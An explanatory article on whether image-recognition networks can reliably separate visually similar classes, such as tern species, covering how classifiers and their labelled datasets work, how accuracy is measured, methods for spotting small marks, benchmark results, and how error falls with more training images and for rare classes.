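# Can image recognition reliably tell visually similar classes apart?

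## What it means to separate similar classes, and how success is measured

Image classification assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "teapot" or "aeroplane". Most of this is now done with deep neural networks, programs that adjust millions of internal numbers until their outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The difficulty depends heavily on the list. The common tern and the Arctic tern, for instance, are both grey seabirds with black caps. *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (2026) describes the common tern as having an orange bill with a black tip, and the Arctic tern as having a short, all-red bill and very short legs. In a photograph of a distant bird, the black tip may cover a few pixels.

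People also confuse Arctic terns with common terns. In a user study in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), participants accepted or rejected a classifier's answers on bird photographs. For one classifier, twelve participants accepted "Arctic tern" when the bird was a common tern.

Whether a deep network can reliably tell the two terns apart, given enough labelled photographs of both, depends on what "enough" and "reliably" mean. There are good reasons for the common view that enough photographs will let a network separate these terns, or any other pair of classes that people have names for. But that view defines neither term clearly, and "reliably" is the vaguer of the two.

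Sorting images into visually similar classes within one broader category, such as species of bird or models of car, is called fine-grained recognition. Wei, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning*, define it by small variation between classes combined with large variation within each class, and illustrate it with four species of tern. A diving Arctic tern may look more like a diving common tern than like an Arctic tern on its nest. Changes of pose don't cause this confusion between very different classes, such as cats and teapots. Living things are especially difficult to classify this finely. Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017), in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*, point out that members of one species differ by sex and age, whereas mass-produced objects of one model typically differ only in things like pose, lighting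 and colour.

### How a classifier learns

To a computer a colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes the grid through a long series of layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before, and ends with a much shorter list, the features. ResNet-50, for years a workhorse of the field, produces 2,048 of them. Call that list $z$. Each class $k$ has its own list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and the score for the class is

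$$y_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k .$$

A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{y_k}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}} .$$

Suppose the common tern scores 2.0, the Arctic tern 1.5, and every other class far less. The two terns' probabilities are then about 0.62 and 0.38, so the classifier outputs "common tern".

Training consists of correcting such answers. If the label is "Arctic tern", the usual measure of error, called the loss, is $-\ln 0.38$, or about 0.97. If the network had given Arctic tern a probability of 0.99, the loss would have been 0.01. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight in the network would reduce the loss, and moves each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this for each batch of images, and normally goes through the whole collection dozens of times.

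For a lookalike pair, one line of algebra is worth having. The Arctic tern outscores the common tern when

$$(w_A - w_C)\cdot z + (b_A - b_C) > 0 ,$$

so the choice rests entirely on features that tend to take different values for the two birds. If the features carry no trace of the bill tip or the legs, or of anything else that differs between the species, no setting of these weights will separate them.

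Almost everyone starts with a network that has been pretrained on a large general collection of images, rather than with random weights, and then trains it on the task at hand. *How many labels do you need?* (2026), a study of marine species recognition, compares the two main kinds of pretraining. In the older kind, the network learns to name the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels. The program shows the network altered views of the same image and adjusts it until it produces consistent features for them. DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised network, learned from 142 million images.

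A user with some labelled tern images can then fine-tune the pretrained network, which means continuing to train all or most of its weights on the new images. A linear probe takes less computation because it keeps the network frozen and trains only the final $w_k$ and $b_k$. Since a probe can't create new features, it also tests the existing ones. Good accuracy shows that $z$ already contained the difference between the terns in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Poor accuracy could mean that the features lack the difference or that the user had too few labelled images to find it.

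### Where the labelled pictures come from

The labels themselves have to come from somebody, and who that is matters more for terns than for teapots.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the builders of ImageNet collected images through search engines and paid crowd workers to check them. Class names came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each class, the builders sent the WordNet synonyms to several image search engines, added broader words to get more results ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound"), and repeated the searches in other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at a grid of candidate images beside a definition of the class and selected every image that contained the object, according to *From ImageNet to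 Image Classification* (2020). The builders included an image only if a "convincing majority" of workers chose it. They noticed that harder classes needed more votes. For example, confirming that an image showed a Burmese cat might take five workers, far more than confirming that it showed a cat.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, stress that workers labeling ImageNet were asked only whether the named object was present, and were not offered similar classes as alternatives. This works well enough for objects like teapots, but someone who has never heard of the other cat breeds can confirm a picture of the wrong one in good faith. ImageNet contains faulty labels and some classes that overlap. It is also more fine-grained than its reputation suggests, with 120 dog breeds among its 1,000 classes.

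iNaturalist, a website and app for recording wildlife, works quite differently. Volunteers upload an observation, which consists of photographs (or sounds) with a date and a place, and other users propose names for the organism. According to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, an observation normally becomes "Research Grade" when more than two thirds of the people identifying it agree on a species or something narrower. So the label is a consensus of interested amateurs and specialists who were free to suggest any name they liked. When iNaturalist had more than 2,750 validators re-examine a sample of 10,000 observations in 2024, Research Grade labels proved correct 95% of the time on average.

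Researchers have turned these records into a series of datasets. The 2017 version covers 5,089 species, each with sightings from at least 20 different people. Its successor iNat2021, which Van Horn, Cole and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections*, has 2.7 million training images of 10,000 species. Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) note in *RealBirdID* that earlier datasets drawn from iNaturalist contain only Research Grade images, so the consensus rule mostly excludes birds whose species the community could not agree on. Scores on these datasets therefore mainly measure performance on animals that people could identify.

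Experts and laboratories supply the remaining kind of collection. *WoodBR-Cross* (2026), for example, is a public set of wood images for identifying tree species. Collections like this tend to be small because only a specialist can reliably tell the categories apart, according to *Fine-grained image recognition*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional body.

### From a test set to a score

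A network with millions of weights can memorise its training images, so its accuracy on them proves little. Dataset builders therefore hold back a test set from training. How they divide the images determines what the test measures. For iNat2017, Van Horn and colleagues put all of a person's photographs of a species in either the training set or the test set, so that a network could not identify the species from that person's camera, favourite locations or backgrounds. For iNat2021, they divided the images by date instead and let the same photographer appear in both sets, reasoning that a real system has to identify new sightings after training on earlier ones. *WoodBR-Cross* puts all images of a given tree in either the training set or the test set, because images of the same trunk share more than their species.

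The standard measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's highest-scoring class matches the label. It is a sensible summary when all classes have about the same number of test images. A confusion matrix is more informative. It is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the images with that combination. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and a large number elsewhere means the model often mistakes that row's class for that column's.

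Pair accuracy measures how often a model picks the right class when it is tested only on images from two given classes and can answer only with one of those two. Random guessing gives 50% when the two classes are equally common.

The gap between top-1 accuracy and pair accuracy can be enormous. Imagine a test of 200 equally common bird species with 50 images each, and a model that is perfect except that it chooses at random between common and Arctic terns. On average its confusion matrix looks like this:

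| True class | Answer: common tern | Answer: Arctic tern | Answer: correct other species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tern | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Arctic tern | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| The other 198 species | 0 | 0 | 9,900 |

There are 50 errors in 10,000 images, so overall accuracy is 99.5%. Pair accuracy for the terns is 50%, and a person who wants to know which tern is nesting on a beach would do as well with a coin. More generally, if a model is perfect outside one pair and has pair accuracy $a$ on that pair, its overall accuracy over $K$ equally common classes is

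$$1 - \frac{2}{K}(1-a) .$$

The more classes a test has, the harder this failure is to see in overall accuracy. With 10,000 classes, the same model scores 99.99% despite being useless for telling terns apart. Averaging accuracy class by class does not help, because in a balanced test that average equals overall accuracy.

### Three meanings of "reliably"

The first thing people may mean by "reliably" is high average accuracy, and recent results support the claim in that sense. In 2021 a ResNet-50 trained on the full iNat2021 collection reached 76.0% top-1 accuracy over its 10,000 species, where random guessing would get 0.01%. By 2025 a linear probe on the frozen features of *DINOv3* (2025), a newer self-supervised network, reached 89.8%. But by the same arithmetic as above, if test images are evenly spread over the species, the remaining 10.2% error could come entirely from 1,020 separate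 pairs of species that the model tells apart no better than chance, with every other species classified perfectly. Errors are unlikely to be distributed this way, but the average alone can't rule it out.

A stricter standard is high accuracy on the hardest pairs. NeWT, a set of 164 two-way tasks that Van Horn and colleagues published alongside iNat2021, includes 102 that require a model to distinguish two visually similar species. The best features they tried, with a linear classifier on top, averaged 80.6% over all 164 tasks. This is a much weaker result than the 76.0% above, since random guessing would score 50%. On the species pairs alone, SimCLR, a self-supervised method, scored about 66%. These networks are old. *Mind the Gap* (Stevens, Rayeed and Kline, 2025) tested stronger features on the same pairs. With ten training images per task, the best features reached 70% accuracy, though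 accuracy kept rising with more images.

Progress on hard pairs can also have little effect on average accuracy. In *QuIC*, Wu and Chang (2026) modified the final scoring step of a small network so that it could use combinations of features, and tested it on CUB-200-2011, a benchmark of 200 bird species. Overall accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.5%. Errors between American crow and common raven fell from eight to two, and between Arctic and common tern from seven or eight to one. Part of this improvement may be luck, because the benchmark has only about 29 test images per species and Wu and Chang chose the most confused pairs to compare. Even seven fewer tern errors would raise overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

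Users in the field usually care about accuracy on new images, taken by other people for other purposes. A test set drawn from the same collection as the training set measures this only partly, because both sets reflect how that collection was assembled. In *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC*, Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2020) took five leading methods trained on CUB-200-2011 and tested them on 19,698 Research Grade photographs of the same 200 species from iNaturalist. The best published accuracy on CUB-200-2011 was then around 90%, but accuracy on the iNaturalist photographs was around 50%. The new photographs had not been filtered, and some were of poor quality or showed a nest or eggs with no bird. But most contained a recognisable bird of the right species, so the nests and eggs probably account for only part of the drop.

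## How a trained network picks out small visual differences

Trained networks can score around 90% on CUB-200-2011, even though the mark that separates two species may be only a few pixels wide. For example, some small birds have an eye-ring, a narrow circle of pale feathers around the eye, and their close relatives don't. Following the eye-ring through a network shows where a small difference can get lost.

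### From pixels to features

Suppose the eye-ring spans 2% of the bird's length, and the bird is 150 pixels long in an image 224 pixels wide, a standard input size. The ring is then 3 pixels across, which leaves at best one dark pixel for the eye and eight pale pixels around it. If the same photograph enters the network at 518 pixels, a common choice with DINOv2, the bird is 347 pixels long and the ring is about 7 pixels across. The larger input adds detail only if the camera captured it, because stretching a small photograph to 518 pixels enlarges the ring without adding information about it.

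In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, the early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. For example, a 3-by-3 filter might have −8 in the middle and 1 in the other eight cells. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the result is 0 over plain plumage, where all nine pixels are equal. When the middle pixel is a dark eye (0.1) and the other eight are medium-grey feathers (0.4), the result is 8 × 0.4 − 8 × 0.1 = 2.4. With pale feathers (0.9), it is 6.4. Training produces filters like this one, or less regular ones, by adjusting the weights to reduce the loss.

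Later layers combine these results into responses to larger patterns, and the grid shrinks. In ResNet-50, a 224-by-224-pixel image ends up as a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The network then averages each number over the 49 positions to get the feature list $z$. If one of the numbers is large at the eye-ring's position and zero everywhere else, averaging divides it by 49.

Vision transformers, the other main type of network, handle this differently. DINOv2, for example, cuts the image into square patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 256 patches at 224 pixels and 1,369 at 518. A 3-pixel mark fills less than 5% of the area of its patch, and a 7-pixel mark fills a quarter. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and, layer after layer, updates each list with a weighted mix of the others. An extra list, the class token, gathers information from the patches in the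 same way and can serve as the features at the end. The weight of patch $i$ in the class token's mix is

$$a_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}} ,$$

where the network computes $q$ from the class token and $k_i$ from the patch, and $d$ is the length of both. This is called attention. Because the weights depend on the image, the patch with the eye can receive 20% of the total instead of an equal share of 1/256.

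Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, measured how well each stage of a network separates classes by training linear probes on the outputs of successive blocks of a ResNet-50. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 everyday classes. Probe accuracy rose with depth, although the third of the four blocks did almost as well as the last. At the second block, the probes often mistook flatfish for men, because many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding up the catch. This confusion had mostly disappeared by the last block. In a vision transformer, probes on the early layers got better and then worse as training went on, while those on the later layers kept improving. Later layers may therefore still separate classes that are hard to tell apart from an early layer's output.

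### From features to a choice

The difference between two classes' scores, which settled the choice between the terns, also gives the odds. Divide one class's softmax probability by another's, and the denominator they share cancels. What remains, after taking the natural logarithm, is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot z + b_i - b_j .$$

A feature that has the same weight for two species does not affect the choice between them, however strong the feature is. Feathers, beak and sky, for example, may all produce large numbers in $z$ without helping the network tell two warblers apart.

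Suppose the network gives the two species equal probability before the eye ring is counted, and the weight on the eye-ring feature is 4 higher for the ringed species. If a visible ring raises that feature by 0.6, the log-odds rise by 2.4. The odds for the ringed species become about 11 to 1, a probability of 92% between these two species. If a small image or the averaging step cuts the feature's rise to a tenth, the probability is only 56%. Larger weights could make up for the weak signal, but they would also amplify random variation in the feature.

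All this assumes that $z$ retains some information about the eye-ring. If the frozen network has discarded that information, neither a linear probe nor a more elaborate classifier on the same features can recover it, however many labelled photographs the user adds. Pretraining can easily discard a mark that none of its tasks depended on.

A probe can also miss a difference that $z$ contains. For example, two features might be both high or both low in one species, but one high and one low in the other. No weighted sum of the two features separates the species, but a small additional network could.

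### Fine-tuning, larger images and closer crops

Fine-tuning can recover lost marks because it adjusts the whole network, including any filter that blurs the eye-ring into the surrounding feathers. In *A Large-Scale Study on the Accuracy vs Cost Trade-offs*, Rios, Surya and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of fine-tuning. They ran more than 2,000 experiments with nine pretrained networks, some convolutional and some transformer, on 17 fine-grained datasets. For each dataset, they first used held-out training images to choose a learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. They then repeated the runs with different random seeds.

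The study compares six ways of training and testing, but only on four of the datasets: CUB-200-2011, FGVC-Aircraft and two collections of soybean leaves. Fine-tuning a network instead of keeping it frozen raised accuracy by up to 60% in relative terms, enough to raise a score of 50% to 80%. It also made training take up to 279% longer, or nearly four times as long, but had almost no effect on the speed of the finished classifier. These are the largest changes, and typical ones may be much smaller.

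Using larger images was less worthwhile. Going from 224 to 384 pixels raised accuracy by at most 26%, while training took up to 217% longer and the finished classifier processed up to 82% fewer images per second. With frozen networks, larger images sometimes reduced accuracy. This may be because the pretrained filters fit parts of a certain size in pixels, and a frozen network can't adjust when the parts get bigger.

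Computation grows quickly with resolution because the whole image is enlarged, including background such as sky. Kriuk and Sobhy (2026), in *When Does Looking Closer Pay Off?*, note that doubling the width and height from 224 to 448 pixels gives a vision transformer four times as many patches. Most of the computation then grows fourfold, and the part that compares patches with one another grows sixteenfold.

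A cheaper idea is to find the part of the image that matters and spend the effort there. Counterfactual Attention Learning (CAL), which Yongming Rao and colleagues published in 2021, does this with attention maps, grids of weights that mark regions of the image. These maps come from an extra layer and are separate from the attention inside a transformer. The method works as follows:

1. The network computes its usual grid of features for the whole image. The extra layer turns this grid into several maps, which may come to mark parts such as the head or a wing.
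2. For each map $A$, the network pools the features with the map's weights, so that marked positions count most. It joins the resulting lists and computes class scores $y(A)$ from them.
3. During training, the program repeats the second step with random maps $\bar{A}$ and subtracts the new scores from the old ones: $y_{\text{effect}} = y(A) - y(\bar{A})$.
4. The loss rewards a high value of $y_{\text{effect}}$ for the correct class. If random maps give the same scores as the learned ones, the difference is zero and the loss stays high. This pushes the maps towards regions that help to identify the class.
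5. The program also uses the maps to alter the training images. It crops and enlarges a marked region, or masks it so that the network has to classify the bird from its other parts.
6. At test time, the network classifies the whole image, then an enlarged crop of the marked region, and combines the two results.

Rios and colleagues found that CAL raised accuracy by up to 54% over ordinary fine-tuning and lengthened training by up to 154%. The second pass over the crop cut the number of images processed per second by up to 90%. When they kept CAL for training but dropped the crop at test time, accuracy fell by at most 9% and speed rose by up to 825%. So most of the benefit came from CAL's effect on training rather than from the crop at test time. An extension that swaps marked regions between two training images of the same class raised accuracy by up to a further 38%, but it also made training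 much longer.

Kriuk and Sobhy reached a similar result with a different method. Their network first processes the image at 224 pixels, as 256 patches, and ranks them by the class token's attention. It then replaces each of the top 64 with four finer patches from a 448-pixel version and classifies the mixture. They tested this on five datasets with a small DINOv2 network, training each version twice. Choosing patches by attention beat choosing them at random by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points, and the advantage reached 4.2 points among the third of test images with the smallest objects. Choosing the patches nearest the centre of the frame scored within about one point of choosing by attention on every dataset, so much of the advantage has to do with how people take photographs.

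The method mainly saved computation. On four of the five datasets, it showed no difference in accuracy from a network that processed the whole image at 448 pixels, and it needed 56% of the computation. To make the comparison fair, the full-size network was given the same extra training signal, a loss on its answer to the small version of the image. Without that signal the full-size network did worse, so once again part of the apparent benefit of looking closer came from training.

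Written descriptions can also direct training towards small marks. In *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation*, Venkataramanan, Ickler and Denzler (2026) trained a "teacher" network on bird photographs and sentences describing each bird's features. At the same time, they trained a "student" network, which received only the photographs, to match the teacher's outputs and attention. In one comparison on CUB-200-2011, the student reached 93.0% accuracy, against 90.3% for an ordinary vision transformer. The student still reached 91.4% when random numbers replaced the sentences, so the content of the descriptions accounts for 1.6 points of the gain and the teacher-and-student arrangement for the other 1.1.

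### The best results so far

Specialist networks provide the strongest evidence for the view that enough labelled photographs will separate almost any named classes. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares leading specialist scores from earlier papers with those of multimodal language models, which did worse on all of these datasets. The table shows the specialist scores beside those of two newer methods, FG-LUPI (the teacher-and-student method above) and SCOPE (from *Beyond Frequency*, 2025).

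| Dataset | Classes | Leading specialist | SCOPE (2025) | FG-LUPI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 bird species | 93.1% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 car models | 97.1% | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 dog breeds | 97.3% | not given | 95.1% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 aircraft variants | 95.4% | 93.2% | 94.0% |

Random guessing would score 1% or less on each of these four benchmarks. Neither newer method beats the older scores, and those for birds and dogs date from 2022. Progress has nearly stopped, partly because scores of 93% to 97% leave little room for improvement. Copies of training images in the test sets may inflate some scores.

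Accuracy gaps of about a percentage point between methods don't mean much. *Beyond Frequency* presents its 93.2% on FGVC-Aircraft as a new record, although the 95.4% result had appeared the year before. Training details can matter more than the method. In *Elusive Images*, Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues retrained several leading methods with the same pretraining and, as far as possible, the same settings. WS-DAN, an older method that crops and masks images much as CAL does, then beat the more recent SIM-Trans.

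*DINOv3* is stronger evidence in one respect, because nobody designed its features for a particular subject such as birds or cars. It reached 89.8% accuracy on iNaturalist 2021 with a linear probe, which classifies images using only weighted sums of the network's frozen features. Those features therefore already contained most of the information needed to tell 10,000 species apart. The network has 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

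Training a network of that size created a problem for recognising small marks. *DINOv3* reports that in models with more than about 300 million parameters, the features of individual patches got worse during long training runs, even though the network was getting better at summarising whole images. The remedy, Gram anchoring, compares every patch in an image with every other patch and keeps the pattern of similarities close to that of an earlier version of the network, from before the decline. The developers then trained smaller networks to imitate the large one. One of these, a widely used size called ViT-L, performs nearly as well on a variety of tasks, so users don't need to run the full 7-billion-parameter network.

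### What strong networks still get wrong

A network with 93.1% accuracy on CUB-200-2011 misclassifies about 400 of the 5,794 test photographs. If different networks made different errors, combining the networks might remove many of them. *Elusive Images* tests whether they do. Anderson and colleagues trained six methods, including a plain ResNet-50 and a plain vision transformer, five times each on each dataset. They counted how many of the 30 trained networks classified each test image correctly.

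Every dataset had many images that all 30 networks got right and a smaller group that all 30 got wrong, which Anderson and colleagues call elusive. One elusive image is a photograph of a pomarine jaeger, a large seabird. A vote among the networks would also get it wrong, since none of them gave the right answer.

Some elusive images have wrong labels or don't properly represent their class. Others show an unusual pose, a camouflaged animal or a distracting second object. Anderson and colleagues also looked at hard images, which between one and ten of the 30 networks got right. Many of the difficult images have no obvious problem, and they consider these the most interesting because they ought to be solvable. Small objects were harder to classify in two of the bird collections, NABirds and a set of iNaturalist photographs of the CUB species, but most of the other datasets showed no such relationship,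 so higher resolution alone will not fix every error.

The study also measured how strongly the networks confuse particular pairs of classes. For each image of either class, it took the probabilities that a network gives to the two classes. It then used a symmetric form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, to calculate how far apart the two classes' probabilities are. A value near zero means that the networks give both classes much the same probabilities. The common tern scores 35.91 when paired with the American pipit, a small brown songbird, but only 0.52 when paired with Forster's tern. The bird collections contain whole groups of species with similarly low scores, often within one family.

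A network that classifies ordinary photographs well can still be fragile on similar classes when the images are slightly altered. Yu and colleagues made small changes to test images, chosen to disturb the features as much as possible. With DINOv2 features, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 25.9% on the bird dataset CUB-200-2011, and from 93.4% to 42.4% on CIFAR-100, where most classes differ more. A small shift in the features is more likely to move an image across the boundary between two classes when they are similar. But a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels lost slightly less accuracy on the birds (15 points) than on CIFAR-100 (18 points). These were deliberate attacks, so the results are only weak evidence of how often ordinary blur or noise causes an error.

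Fröhlich and colleagues looked for classes that are hard for more than one kind of network. They turned each network's confusion matrix into a graph, with a point for every class and an arrow from one class to another wherever the network mistakes the first for the second. Thicker arrows mean more frequent mistakes, and the total thickness of the arrows leaving a class is the share of its images that the network gets wrong.

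On CIFAR-100, the five hardest classes for a ResNet-50 were otter, man, lizard, seal and girl. For a vision transformer they were boy, bowl, girl, otter and pine tree. Fröhlich and colleagues conclude that some classes are intrinsically harder than others. The two lists share only otter and girl, but two random picks of five from 100 classes would overlap that much only about 2% of the time. The networks agree more on the easiest classes, with motorcycle, road and sunflower among the five easiest for both.

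When 31 volunteers labelled the photographs of men, women, boys, girls and babies, they also confused boys, girls and babies with one another. They changed their answer 17% of the time when shown the same photograph again. CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide, which often hides the details needed to tell these classes apart, and there is no agreed age at which a baby becomes a boy or a girl.

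Maple and oak trees were another frequently confused pair, apparently because of the choice of photographs. The maples in CIFAR-100 often have red or yellow autumn leaves, while the oaks are mostly green. When Fröhlich and colleagues recoloured five pictures of each tree, the ResNet-50 classified two of the five oaks as maples and gave the other three a higher probability of being maples. Ten pictures are a small test, but the results suggest that the network had learned a real, visible difference between the two sets of photographs, which was partly a difference in season.

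## How many examples each class needs

People who say that a network can learn to tell maples from oaks, or any other similar pair, usually add "given enough data". The claim implies that errors keep falling towards zero as the number of labelled photographs grows. A simple formula often describes how errors fall in practice:

$$\text{err}(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images per class, $a$ sets how much error more images can remove, and $b$ sets how quickly they remove it. The floor $c$ is the error that more images of the same kind cannot remove. Wrong labels, photographs that don't show the difference between the classes, and frozen features that don't capture it all raise the floor.

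Suppose $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.5. Using four times as many images then halves the removable part of the error. The table shows the resulting error for a low floor and a high floor.

| Images per class | Removable error | Total error, $c = 0.02$ | Total error, $c = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12% | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 6% | 8% | 26% |
| 400 | 3% | 5% | 23% |
| 2,500 | 1.2% | 3.2% | 21.2% |

Going from 400 to 2,500 images means collecting 2,100 more photographs of every class. This removes more than a third of the remaining errors with the low floor, but only about one in thirteen with the high floor. In the second case, the effort would be better spent on finding out why the floor is so high.

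Nobody knows $c$ in advance, but a user can estimate it by training on, say, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the available images, then fitting the formula to the measured error rates. The formula has three unknowns, so the fit needs at least three training sizes. More are better because each measured error rate depends partly on chance.

### Measured curves

In *How many images do I need?*, Shahinfar, Meek and Falzon (2020) trained six convolutional networks on 10 to 1,000 images per class from camera traps, which animals set off by walking past. They did this separately for collections from Australia, the Serengeti and Wisconsin, each with six common species, a class for empty frames and a class for everything else. The networks typically improved more slowly after 150 images per class and only slightly after 500, so they recommended that ecologists plan for 150 to 500.

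They also fitted a rule of thumb for recall, the share of a class's images that the model gets right:

$$\text{recall} \approx 0.32 + 0.09\,\ln n .$$

This rule gives a recall of about 53% at 10 images, 77% at 150 and 94% at 1,000. Every doubling of the number of images adds six points, so the rule can't hold beyond about 1,900 images, where it passes 100%. It also explained only about half of the variation in recall between runs. The study's headline accuracy, 94% on average, is much higher than its average recall of 72% because accuracy also counts every image correctly not assigned to a class. With eight equally common classes, a model that never answers "kangaroo" would still have 87.5% accuracy for kangaroos.

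The 150 to 500 range is weak evidence of how many examples visually similar classes need. Shahinfar and colleagues chose species because they were common, not because they looked alike, and tested the networks on images from the same camera sites as the training images.

Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, ran a newer version of the experiment with images from other sources. He started from DeepFaune, an openly released classifier of European wildlife built on DINOv2, and fine-tuned it for 28 classes found in the United Kingdom. Accuracy on photographs from a British volunteer project was 87.9% with all 42,719 training images and 88.7% with a tenth of them, about 150 per class. Removing nine tenths of the images therefore made no detectable difference, though three runs of each are too few to establish that the two accuracies are equal.

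The 150 images added to what DeepFaune had already learned from its French contributors' camera traps. A team starting with a general network, or with species that no earlier model covers, might need many more.

Fergus gives telling red and grey squirrels apart as a main reason for the work, because British law protects the native reds and treats the greys as invasive. The test set contained 2,742 images of grey squirrels and three of red squirrels, all from one sequence, and no model identified the red squirrel correctly. The flat curve therefore gives no evidence of how many images a model needs to tell the two apart.

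Fergus's results for deer are more informative. The model trained on all the images misclassified 7.6% of the roe deer photographs (407) as fallow deer. When he applied the same training to a newer DeepFaune built on DINOv3, without adding photographs of either species, the number of these errors fell to 126.

PlantCLEF, a yearly plant identification contest, also shows how much the method matters. Its training set has 1.4 million images of 7,806 species, or about 180 per species. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (Erten, Gustineli and Cheung, 2026) reports that a DINOv2 network with frozen features reached 63.7% top-1 accuracy on photographs of single plants, and 75.9% after the organisers fine-tuned the whole network. A plot of accuracy against the number of training images, made with the frozen network, could therefore level off well below the accuracy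 that the same photographs allow.

Other curves have barely begun to flatten. *StreetTree* (2026), a benchmark for naming tree species, fine-tuned a network on 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of its training set. Top-1 accuracy on the more frequent species was 2.9%, 7.4%, 16.1% and 30.3%. Each tenfold increase in data brought a larger gain than the one before. The formula above can't reproduce this pattern because it describes the later part of learning, after a network has got past near-total failure. A forecast from a small pilot study of these trees would have been far too low. Even with all the data, the right species was among the network's five best guesses only 52% of the time.

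### Scaling to 214 million images

Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) took the same idea much further in *BIOCLIP 2*. They assembled 214 million images of living things, covering about 952,000 species and other biological groups, and used them to train a vision-language model, which learns from images together with text. One network turns a photograph into features $z$, and another turns each label into a list of numbers $t_k$ of the same length. Training raises the softmax probability of the right label among the labels in the batch, with $t_k$ replacing an ordinary classifier's weights $w_k$. The labels can give the full classification, from kingdom down to species, so two species of the same genus share most of their text. A species with few photographs can therefore benefit from photographs of its relatives.

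On NABirds, a collection of North American bird photographs, BioCLIP 2 reached 74.9% accuracy from the species' names alone, 82.4% with one labelled photograph per species, and 92.4% with five. DINOv2 reached 73.7% with five. Gu and colleagues removed copies of the test images from BioCLIP 2's training set, but other photographs of the same species could remain. The network may therefore have been trained on hundreds of pictures of a bird before it was given the five, so these results don't show that five photographs are enough.

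Researchers pretrained versions of a model on 1, 10 and 50 million images. For 81 bird species whose males and females look different, they trained a simple species classifier on the model's features for females and tested it on males. They did the same with young animals and adults. Accuracy rose steadily with the size of the pretraining set. The features also got better at telling males from females and young from adults, which might seem to conflict with recognizing a species across sexes and ages.

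Both can improve because the features are a long list of numbers, with room for several kinds of difference. Let $\delta$ be the change in $z$ from a female to a male of one species. It changes the log-odds between species $i$ and $j$ by

$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot\delta .$$

If $\delta$ is perpendicular to $w_i - w_j$, the product is zero, and the male's different plumage has no effect on the choice of species, however large $\delta$ is. Gu and colleagues measured how much of the variation between sexes and between ages lay along the directions that separate species, and found that this share shrank as the training set grew.

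The pretraining images were labelled only by species, but they could include both sexes. Only the small classifier on top was trained without images of males. A user who has photographs only of females can therefore benefit from pretraining on someone else's collection, if that collection includes males. The experiment did not test whether a network could recognise the males of a species if all its training images of that species, including those used in pretraining, showed females.

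BioCLIP 2's advantage was much smaller on camera-trap images. With five examples per class, it scored 67.7% and DINOv2 scored 66.8%. This may be because the main source of BioCLIP 2's training images supplied 151 million pictures from volunteers but only about 618,000 from camera traps.

### Rare classes and common lookalikes

BioCLIP 2's 214 million images average about 225 per group, but flowering plants, insects and birds have millions of images, and some kinds of microbe have a dozen or fewer. Most wildlife image collections have a long tail, meaning that a few classes have a great many images and many classes have very few.

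In *Performance of Computer Vision Algorithms for Fine-Grained Classification Using Crowdsourced Insect Images*, Pucci, Kalkman and Stowell (2025) measured how the number of images per species affects accuracy, using 849,296 photographs of 3,087 European beetle species taken by volunteers. The 101 most common species supplied half the images, and the rarest had two each. The best of nine networks reached 89.8% top-1 accuracy overall, but accuracy was below 70% for almost 2,000 species. For species with fewer than 20 images, it was only 15–20%. This range is rough because even a species with 20 images has only about four for testing.

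Scarcity does two kinds of damage. A network may have too few examples to learn what distinguishes the rare species. It also learns how common each class is, and this tips close decisions towards the common one. For a rare species $r$ and a common lookalike $c$, an ideal classifier's log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p_r}{p_c} = \ln\frac{P(\text{image}\mid r)}{P(\text{image}\mid c)} + \ln\frac{n_r}{n_c} .$$

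The first term on the right measures how much better the image fits the rare species, and the second compares the numbers of training images. Suppose a rare beetle has 20 training photographs and a lookalike has 2,000. A new photograph shows a faint spot that is 20 times as frequent on the rare beetle. The odds that it is the rare beetle are 20 × 20/2,000, or 1 to 5, so the classifier gives the rare beetle a probability of 17% and names the lookalike. This doesn't happen with a teapot and a cat, because the image fits one class millions of times better than the other.

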